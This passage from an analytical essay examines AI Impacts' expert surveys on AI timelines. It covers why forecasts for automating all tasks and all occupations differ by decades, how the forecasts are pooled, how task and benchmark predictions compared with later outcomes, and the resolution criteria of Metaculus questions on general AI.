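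AI Impacts then turned each person's three pairs into a continuous curve, using the gamma distribution. This is a family of curves that start at zero and rise toward 1:

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*/*θ*</sup> *x*<sup>*k*−1</sup> *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> d*x*

Here *t* is the number of years after the survey, *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 1. If a respondent gave probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> for the years *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub>, the fitting procedure picks the *k* and *θ* that make the total squared error as small as possible:

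Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *F*(*t<sub>i</sub>*))²

The combined forecast for any year is the plain average of all *n* respondents' curves, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%:

*P*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F<sub>j</sub>*(*t*)

A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that most of the fits were acceptable but some were very poor, mainly at the ends. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski therefore replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that go through all three points. The combined forecasts hardly changed, so the choice of curve doesn't explain the gap between the task and occupation dates.

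Whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities matters much more. Respondents who named years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their earlier surveys. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

The effect is easy to see in the answers as people typed them, before any curve fitting. Adamczewski reports the medians for 2023:

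| What respondents gave | Tasks (HLMI) | Occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

When AI Impacts asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years away, but when it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was only 30%.

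The table also shows that the gap between tasks and occupations was already in the raw answers to both versions of the question. People who named years put a 50% chance of FAOL fifty years later than a 50% chance of HLMI. People who gave probabilities thought HLMI was fifteen times as likely as FAOL to arrive within 20 years.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 2116 date for FAOL depends heavily on a fitted curve. The last year in the fixed-years version of the question was 2073, and at least half of the people who got that version gave FAOL a chance of 10% or less by then. For those people, the year when the chance reaches 50% comes entirely from the curve. The 2116 date is 43 years after the last year that group was asked about. A gamma curve also has to approach 1 eventually, so someone who thinks machines will never do every job still counts as expecting it one day. By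 the original method, the combined forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. It is safer to read 2116 as "not for a very long time, if ever" than as a date.

### Explanations that fall short

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible explanations. Some of these can be checked against other answers in the same survey.

Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". People who got the FAOL question were free to allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research. Suppose this clause were the only real difference between the questions. Then the chance of FAOL by 2047 would have to be at least as high as the chance that no disruption occurs multiplied by the chance of HLMI if none does:

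P(FAOL by 2047) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI by 2047, given no disruption)

The left side is below 20% and the last term is 50%, so the chance of no disruption would have to be below 40%. AI researchers would then have to see a chance above 60% that something will seriously disrupt science before 2047. The raw medians imply an even lower chance, under 7%, of getting through the next 20 years without disruption. AI itself could cause a disruption, but the same respondents gave a median chance of only 5% or 10%, depending on the question, to human extinction or a similar outcome from AI. Lesser disasters would also count, so the clause may account for a few years of the gap, but it can't account for most of it.

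Respondents might also have given dates for adoption, even though AI Impacts told them to ignore it and estimate feasibility. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a description of an economy without workers, and even specialists have misread it that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

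This explanation fits poorly with the answers about particular jobs. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could fully automate four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Adamczewski reports that in the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave a 50% chance for retail salespeople by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. If respondents were thinking of adoption, they expected shops to adopt the machines fairly soon. Adoption could then explain the late FAOL date only if respondents expected some other occupations to stay unautomated for two generations after machines could do them better and more cheaply.

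A few occupations might stay human for decades after machines can do the work, because the law could require a human judge or doctor for as long as voters want one. Still, the blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the gap between the two dates the weirdest part of the results. He asked whether researchers really expect to have AI that is better than people at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". For much of that time, machines would also be better and cheaper at AI research, and people would have to keep choosing not to use them for it.

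A third possibility is that people think of tasks as mental and of occupations as partly physical. The HLMI date would then leave out robotics, and the gap would be the extra time researchers expect robots to need to catch up. Grace and colleagues mention this reading because of their experience testing the questions, when AI Impacts had people take the survey while talking through what they thought each question meant.

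However, AI Impacts also asked the occupations group to name an existing job that would be among the last to become fully automatable. If robotics were the obstacle, one would expect plumbers and roofers. These were the most common categories, sorted by the job families in O\*NET:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
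| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Most of this is desk work, although healthcare includes surgery and some scientists work with their hands. Computer scientists may have picked their own field partly because they know best what is hard about it. Still, these answers suggest that most respondents didn't see manual work as the last obstacle. If mathematician and manager are the last jobs to be automated, leaving physical tasks out of HLMI shouldn't make its date much earlier, because the hardest tasks would still be included.

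### What people take a task to be

A more promising explanation is that respondents thought of a task as narrow and well specified, with a clear beginning and end. A job also involves working out what needs doing, noticing when the instructions are wrong, and being responsible for the result over months or years, so a machine that could do any task it was given might still do a job poorly.

Two of the survey's forecasts come close to testing this directly. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years. Such work is a large part of an AI researcher's job, yet respondents put the occupation of AI researcher further away than any of the survey's 39 tasks, the last of which was 27 years away. The difference of more than eight years must come from what respondents thought the job involves beyond producing good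 papers, or from the word "occupation" itself.

"All occupations" also includes chief executives, generals and heads of government. Respondents could imagine machines carrying out every task on request without being in charge of anything, but this is much harder when the question covers every occupation. Some may have given a later date because they found the idea of machines in charge implausible or unwelcome. Management was the fourth most common answer to the question about the last jobs, which weakly supports this explanation.

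The preceding questions may have influenced the answers as much as the wording did. The occupations group had to date four jobs, think of one that would be among the last to go, and only then say when machines could do them all. This order encourages people to take the word "all" seriously, because the date for every occupation is the date for the hardest one. The HLMI question didn't prompt people to look for the hardest task. As a group they seem not to have done so, since their combined forecast date for HLMI was three years earlier than the one for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. This suggests that people who read "every task" pictured ordinary tasks, though it doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves, because each respondent dated only four of the 39 tasks and most never saw the mathematics problem.

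Finally, many respondents may have had no settled view. The questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), told people it would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". If a group's date for HLMI doubles when people are asked for probabilities instead of years, the group is at least partly making up its forecast on the spot. Respondents also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. Only 10% thought their views on when HLMI would exist differed "a lot" from those of the typical AI researcher, but when Adamczewski looked at how many years people expected it to take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50.

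Respondents' unsettled views explain why a change of wording could have such a large effect, but not why the occupation question gave later dates in all three surveys. Confusion alone should sometimes have pushed the dates the other way. The most likely causes of the consistent direction are the narrow reading of "task" and the request to think of the last job, though neither fully accounts for a gap of decades. The combined FAOL date is also far later than the dates for all four sample occupations, so respondents must have been thinking of still harder jobs or giving a large number to express doubt.

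### What another survey could settle

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle includes "sooner than we thought", so at least some of the dates have presumably moved earlier again. That would not explain the gap between them, since both dates also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and were still 69 years apart.

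Repeating the survey can show whether the gap persists, but it is a poor way to find out what causes it. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year to measure changes in opinion, so the task and occupation questions differ in the same ways each time. To separate the explanations, a survey would have to vary one of these differences at a time for a randomly chosen part of the sample.

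Some of these changes would be simple. If half of the occupations group also saw the clause about disruption, the difference between the halves would show how much the clause matters. To measure the effect of the earlier questions, the survey could ask some people the FAOL question without first asking about the four jobs, and could ask some of the tasks group to first name the task that machines would master last. Adding a sentence saying that tasks include manual work would show the effect of physical tasks.

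Adoption is harder to deal with, because AI Impacts already tells respondents to ignore it and some apparently don't. It might work better to ask for two dates, one for when machines could do every occupation and one for when employers will have replaced the workers. Respondents who can account for adoption in the second date are less likely to let it affect the first.

The effect of reading "task" narrowly would be the hardest to isolate. A longer definition could say that running a business or a research program counts as a task, but respondents in a hurry may miss this. Giving both questions to the same people would probably reveal more. Some would notice the conflict and bring their dates closer together, which would suggest that the original gap was mostly due to wording. Others would keep the dates apart, and AI Impacts could ask them why. No experiment could rule out unsettled views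 as a cause, because people without a firm opinion will respond to almost any change in the question.

Part of this may be testable without a new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers from 2023, when each respondent predicted dates for four randomly assigned tasks. If examples shape what people understand by "every task", respondents who got difficult tasks should have given later dates for HLMI, provided they saw those tasks before the HLMI question.

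### Two dates or one

Adamczewski recommends combining the survey's two conflicting forecasts, and pools all the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each question. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Adamczewski also took the median of the respondents' curves, whereas AI Impacts had taken the mean. The two differ greatly when opinion is polarized, as it was about FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, one cluster of respondents thought it almost impossible that machines would be able to do every occupation by then, another thought it almost certain, and few were in between. Opinion on HLMI was never split this sharply.

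Neither the mean nor the median summarizes such a split well. Suppose four people out of ten give a 95% chance and six give 2%. The mean is about 39%, which is far from anyone's answer, and the median is 2%, which doesn't reflect the four higher answers. If two of the six switch to 95%, the mean rises to about 58%, while the median jumps from 2% to 95%.

Averaging probabilities also lets a minority who gave high chances of FAOL pull the early dates much closer. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median respondent put a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away, but the combined forecast of Grace and colleagues reaches 10% after only 14 years, in 2037. Respondents who gave almost no chance of FAOL hold the average down for centuries.

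Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. Averaging the years is unworkable, since the mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million years. Another standard method, the geometric mean of odds, fails because so many people gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%. Using the median makes little difference to the date at which each question alone reaches a 50% chance, and the date of 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions.

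Adamczewski's case for pooling is partly about consistency. Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, although these gave HLMI dates that differed by a factor of two. If averaging over that effect of wording is acceptable, the argument goes, then so is averaging over the difference between tasks and occupations. But a person who names the year for a 50% chance and a person who names the chance for a given year are certainly talking about the same event, while people asked about tasks and people asked about occupations may not be. If half of the pool was thinking of machines that can do any well-specified task and the other half was thinking of an economy run without people, then the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either.

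The pooled date of 2073 also depends on which questions AI Impacts happened to ask. Even with equal weight for each question, adding a third wording with a different set of answers would move the date without anyone changing their opinion. 2073 is therefore more useful as a reminder of how little the survey establishes than as a forecast. Adamczewski would rather nobody quoted a single year, and suggests giving the range from 2048 to 2103. Even this range hides a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave chances anywhere from 1% to 60% for 2048.

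Adamczewski is more convincing on the other part of the case for pooling, which concerns how readers choose between two dates. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for human-level performance. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the FAOL date. This is a tiny sample, but the pattern is easy to find elsewhere. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospects for conscious machines, cites the AI Impacts series as evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened dramatically. It traces the change through the HLMI dates, and gives the 2022 survey's date as 2050, whereas Grace and colleagues give 2060.

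Leaving out FAOL makes AI researchers look much more confident about this century than they were, because a reader who sees only 2047 will conclude that they expected human-level AI within a normal career. Quoting only 2116 has the opposite effect, suggesting that they barely expected it at all. Quoting both dates is better, but it doesn't help much if the explanation for the gap is wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes both but wrongly says that FAOL requires economic deployment, so its readers have no reason to suspect that the dates conflict.

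## Lists of tasks in expert surveys, and how the forecasts turned out

As well as HLMI and FAOL, the AI Impacts surveys asked about specific tasks, from playing Angry Birds to solving a famous problem in mathematics. It is too early to score the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but some of the dates forecast for tasks have passed, and AI has done at least one task more than twenty years earlier than forecast. The task forecasts therefore give some idea of how well AI researchers predict checkable events.

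### The 32 tasks of 2016 and the 39 of 2023

The task list began with the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). That survey asked a random group of respondents about each of 32 tasks, and one group had only 24 people. In 2023 AI Impacts kept all 32 tasks, whether or not machines could already do them, and added seven. Each respondent estimated when four of the 39 tasks would become feasible, so each task got about 250 answers. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year. AI Impacts combined the answers in the same way as for HLMI.

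The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2019 | By 2033 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2022 | By 2033 |
| Produce a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 | By 2028 |
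| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | By 2033 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | Not asked | 2040 |
| Research and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference | Not asked | 2042 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | 2050 |

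Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecasts in 2023 put 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years. The six exceptions were the last four tasks in the table, along with replicating a published machine learning study and working out the physical laws of a virtual world, which were both 12 years away.

The 2016 team developed its questions by interviewing machine learning researchers, and the tasks reflect what those researchers were working on. Eight of the 39 tasks concern games. The task of sorting long lists of numbers refers to particular neural networks from 2015, and the Angry Birds task comes from a competition at an AI conference. Of the seven tasks added in 2023, five are software or machine learning work.

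The task list leaves out much of the economy. Only four tasks need a robot: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, running a 5-kilometer race and wiring a house. Only phone banking involves serving a customer, and no task involves teaching a class, nursing a patient or managing a team. Most of the tasks have a clear end, and many would take a person a few hours at most. This makes them easier to judge, but it excludes the open-ended parts of a job, which respondents may have had in mind when they predicted such a late date for FAOL.

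The tasks also use very different human baselines. The machine has to match a novice at an unfamiliar computer game, the median employee at laundry, and the world's fastest runners in a 5-kilometer race. A system could therefore fail the list as a whole because it lacks abilities that almost no human has.

### A task that came after "every task"

In 2023 the combined forecast put the open mathematics problem 27 years away and HLMI 24 years away. If "every task" includes solving such a problem, this is the wrong way round. HLMI cannot arrive before any of the tasks it includes, so for each task *i* and each year *t*,

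P(HLMI by *t*) ≤ P(task *i* by *t*)

The 2016 surveys contained no such conflict between HLMI and the listed tasks. The hardest task then, proving publishable theorems, was forecast to be 43 years away, and HLMI 45 years away. The conflict appeared in 2023 because AI Impacts added a harder task, the open problem. Without it, the hardest task would have been forecast to be 22 years away, and the two forecasts would have looked compatible. A task list can show that an aggregate date is too early only if it includes a hard enough task.

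The answers about occupations make the conflict worse. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers only after HLMI had arrived and machines could do all 39 tasks.

Different people answered the two questions, with about 250 dating the mathematics problem and 1,714 dating HLMI. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and averaging can't create the conflict by itself, because if everyone gives HLMI a lower chance than the mathematics problem by a given year, the mean chance is also lower for HLMI. Different samples therefore explain the conflict only if the conflict is due to chance. A chance gap of three years is quite possible, given how widely the answers varied.

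The wording may also have contributed. The task question (quoted in Levermore's 2023 review of the 2016 forecasts) lacks the HLMI question's clause about disruption, so people may have given slightly later dates for tasks.

Another reply is that HLMI may not cover famous open problems. The definition compares machines with "human workers", and solving a problem that no mathematician has been able to solve is arguably not something that workers do. Machines could then reach HLMI while the problem stayed open. This reading is reasonable, although people occasionally do solve such problems, as Grigori Perelman did with one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in the early 2000s. But the same reply doesn't work for surgery, which human workers perform every day.

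The two kinds of forecast have also changed by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of one year. Some difference is natural, because most of the tasks were expected much sooner than HLMI and their dates had less room to move. But if respondents had based their HLMI date on how soon machines could do particular tasks, it is hard to see why that date would move earlier while the dates for most of those tasks moved later.

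### The arithmetic of "all"

Even if respondents had expected machines to solve the mathematics problem a year or two before HLMI, the forecasts would be hard to reconcile. Someone who gives machines a 50% chance of doing the hardest task by 2050 should usually give them a lower chance of doing *all* the tasks by then, because they might still be unable to do one of the others.

Suppose that each of the 39 tasks has a 90% chance of being feasible by some year. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all of them are feasible is

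0.9<sup>39</sup> ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6%. If they stand or fall together, because they all depend on the same advance, it is 90%. The forecasts for the individual tasks are identical in the two cases. To get even odds of completing the list with independent tasks, each would need a chance of about 98.2%.

The truth is presumably somewhere between these cases. Imagine an 80% chance that some general advance makes all 39 tasks feasible, and that without it each task has a separate 50% chance. Each task then has a chance of

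0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

and the chance of all 39 is almost exactly 80%. Now make the general advance less likely, at 50%, and give each task an 80% chance without it. Every task still has a 90% chance, but the chance of all 39 falls to 50%. A forecaster's view of the whole list therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, which the survey didn't ask about.

This can't be estimated from the four dates that each respondent gave, because those dates only show whether people who gave early dates for laundry also gave early dates for theorems. A respondent could expect both in 2035 and still think that one might easily arrive without the other.

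A lower threshold avoids most of the problem. If machines have an independent 90% chance of being able to do each of 39 tasks, there is a 65% chance that they can do at least 35 of them, compared with 1.6% for all 39. This is one reason to expect a long delay between "90% of tasks" and "every task", as respondents to the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues did.

The forecast date for a whole list can be no earlier than the date of its last task, and the two are equal only if the other tasks are sure to be done by then. For the 2023 list, the last task's date is 2050. HLMI covers thousands of tasks, and even with 1,000 independent tasks that each have a 99% chance of being done by a given date, the chance that all are done is about 0.004%. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 must either believe that progress on different tasks is very closely linked or not have been thinking about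 separate tasks at all.

There is a good argument that the tasks are linked, since a single large model can now write essays, software and proofs. The argument is weaker for tasks that need a robot, and the record since 2016 suggests that the tasks are far from fully linked.

### How the 2016 forecasts did

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore tested the forecasts of which tasks would be feasible within five and a half years. Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the forecasts had implied about 9.

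The review also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability *f* that a forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f<sub>i</sub>* − *o<sub>i</sub>*)²

The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. They would have scored worse if every predicted date had been 1.5 times as far away, and worse still if every date had been 1.5 times closer. Levermore concluded that the experts did a fairly good job.

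This seems a little generous. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The experts were about right on how many tasks AI would do, but distinguishing between tasks improved their score very little. This is partly because the scoring rounded forecasts down. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore counted it as 10%. The experts did have some sense of which tasks AI would do first. AI had done four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24.

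Over this period, AI progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, but slower at games and robotics. For example, it could write simple Python programs well before the median forecast of ten years. By Levermore's judgment, it still couldn't fold laundry or beat the best players at Angry Birds, though respondents had expected it to do both within about five years.

Checking the forecasts ten years after the survey would be a better test, because respondents expected AI to be able to do 20 of the 32 tasks by then. That date passed in mid-2026.

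### Forecasts made since 2024

More recent forecasts have mostly used benchmarks, which are easier to score than tasks such as writing a bestseller. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most of the respondents through X and its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they were much more optimistic about AI progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

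| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 40% | 40.7% |

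These forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench, a hacking test. Forecasting published results also requires predicting what companies will publish, and some respondents had expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on this test.

Forecasters who expected slower progress did much worse. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the LEAP panel gave. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute had also found in earlier work that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

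Todd gives two reasons for the errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on some benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores that look almost flat can start to climb quickly.

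*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimated its speed. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts its author made in January 2026 for ten tasks, two in each of five areas. In each area, the author gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the other, which implies about five successes by December. By August 13, AI had clearly done two of the ten, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.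 It had probably also made a simple visual novel, and arguably written a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Overall, AI seemed to the author to be reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted.

AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while progress in logistics roughly matched them. AI was still far from being able to organize a typical wedding for 100 guests.

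### The hardest tasks of 2023, three years later

The mathematics forecasts from 2023 were far too late. Researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem by 2050, and Todd reports that the median date was about 2054 when AI Impacts asked again in December 2024. AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The forecasts were far too late even if that solution turns out to be wrong, because AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

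Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because of an expectation that new insights would be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. Respondents in 2016 put the Putnam milestone in 2050, which now looks just as wrong. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school students.

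Researchers expected AI to be able to produce publishable theorems by 2045. In 2026, AI has produced many results that top journals would presumably want, so the main part of this milestone has arrived about two decades early. The full wording also requires the system to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Solving problems that mathematicians have already posed does not meet this last condition.

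It is less clear how close AI is to writing a machine learning paper, which researchers expected by 2042. The task includes designing and running a study as well as writing it up. AI beat the human expert baseline on RE-Bench in 2025, which suggests it can do much of the technical work. However, Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are unusually tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. The RE-Bench result is therefore some evidence that 2042 is too late, but it doesn't show that AI can already do the whole task.

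Researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house by 2040, and the evidence on this forecast is mostly indirect. Robotics was one of the areas where AI had fallen behind the 2016 forecasts by early 2023, and success in mathematics is weak evidence that a machine can pull cable through a wall. There is therefore much less reason to think that the 2040 date was too late.

### Disputes over whether AI has done a task

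Reviewers disagree about whether AI has done many of the tasks on a list, even though lists are meant to be easier to check than aggregate milestones. Levermore gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks that AI had done by February 2023. The experts were slightly too optimistic if the true number was 7 and far too cautious if it was 15, so how accurate they seem depends partly on who judges the tasks.

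Some of the uncertainty comes from the word "feasible", since a laboratory may be able to do a task it has never tried or has kept secret. Levermore counted only public achievements and accepted that this would miss some. Planned Obsolescence had the same difficulty with organizing a child's birthday party. AI seemed able to do each part, but there was no public example of it doing the whole thing, and the two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed, so the author left the item as unclear.

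Vague standards of quality cause other disputes. One of the 2016 tasks was to write a high-school history essay that would receive "high grades". In the comments on the LessWrong version of Levermore's review, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, an essay by GPT-3.5 got a 5 or perhaps a 6, which the grader thought was not quite a high mark. Levermore thought GPT-4, which came out shortly afterward, would meet the standard. In this case the disagreement delayed the verdict by only a few weeks or months, which hardly matters for a forecast measured in years.

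The exact wording matters more when a task combines several abilities. Planned Obsolescence at first counted the mathematics paper as done because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. The author had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and concluded that AI had met the forecast in spirit, but the objection is fair because the forecast said "write a paper". The Millennium Prize problem could raise a similar issue. The AI Impacts wording requires a solution "without more input from humans", so a strict judge would want to know exactly what the people involved had contributed.

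Respondents may also not know what AI can already do. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* complained that experts in the 2022 survey put several tasks about five years away, although ChatGPT could do some of them within months and AI had clearly done at least one already. The AI Impacts method obscures such cases because its fitted curves start at zero, so even a task that AI has already done gets a future date.

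### Whether early tasks mean an early aggregate

AI solved long-standing open problems in mathematics about 24 years earlier than the 2023 survey forecast. This is some reason to expect HLMI earlier than forecast as well, because the same population of researchers gave both dates. If they underestimated AI at mathematics because they underestimated AI in general, their date for HLMI is probably too late too.

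How far to move it depends on how surprising the early success would be if HLMI were still far away. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that HLMI will come early, and thinks that early success in mathematics has a 90% chance if so and a 60% chance if not. After seeing the success, the chance of early HLMI should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

This is only a modest increase. If early success had just a 10% chance in a world where HLMI comes late, the answer would be about 79%. The size of the increase therefore depends largely on how likely AI is to become this good at mathematics while remaining far from able to do everything else.

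The blog Planned Obsolescence notes that forecasters choose milestones partly because they are easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Proofs are an extreme example because a computer can check them, whereas nobody can check as quickly whether a manager has made the right decision about a new product. The blog's author therefore didn't automatically raise the probability of much larger milestones, even though the small ones were arriving faster than expected.

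In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Forecasters can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think HLMI is decades away, because they believe the benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer timelines.

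Levermore also cautions that people who forecast well over five years may not forecast well over thirty, having found no evidence either way. The forecasts for mathematics suggest that this caution was right. The 2016 respondents did reasonably well on the near-term tasks as a group, but their date for publishable theorems, 2059, now looks decades too late.

The order in which AI achieves tasks is also informative. In 2023 researchers expected AI to solve the open mathematics problem only after HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI has since solved open problems, but in the same year it was still far from being able to organize a wedding, so HLMI had not arrived. Mathematics was evidently a poor choice of last task, and early success there should bring forward the expected date of HLMI less than its place on the list suggests. A robot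 that could wire any new house in 2027 would be stronger evidence that HLMI is near, because it would be much more surprising than success in mathematics if HLMI were still decades away.

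## Task lists that settle a forecasting question or a bet

A question on a forecasting platform needs resolution criteria, which are written conditions for when and how it is settled. Strangers must be able to check these criteria, because people gain or lose points or money depending on the result, and most of them have never met the person who wrote the question. Reviewers of a survey, by contrast, can disagree about whether AI has done a task without anyone losing points or money.

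Without such criteria, a forecast may be impossible to grade. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, an annual review, made nine predictions in October 2026 for the following twelve months, and the last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich gave no definition of AGI. The prediction has no conditions to meet, even though Benaich grades old predictions in public and fairly strictly. A prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, and only two of the previous year's ten counted as fully correct.

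Metaculus, a forecasting platform that anyone can join, has two questions about general AI with much more detailed criteria. According to The Decoder, Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a community forecast and scores each user for accuracy, which gives them a reason to keep their forecasts current.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus opened a question in January 2020 about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints an early version of the criteria. A single system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

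- **Conversation:** reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation.
- **Common sense:** score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande. These are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" must be the trophy.
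- **Mathematics:** match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in its version from about 2015 to 2020. The system may use only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **A video game:** learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, using the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

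Seven months later, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a harder list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, gives the criteria in full:

- **Conversation:** pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
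- **Robotics:** assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use whatever robotic hardware suits the job.
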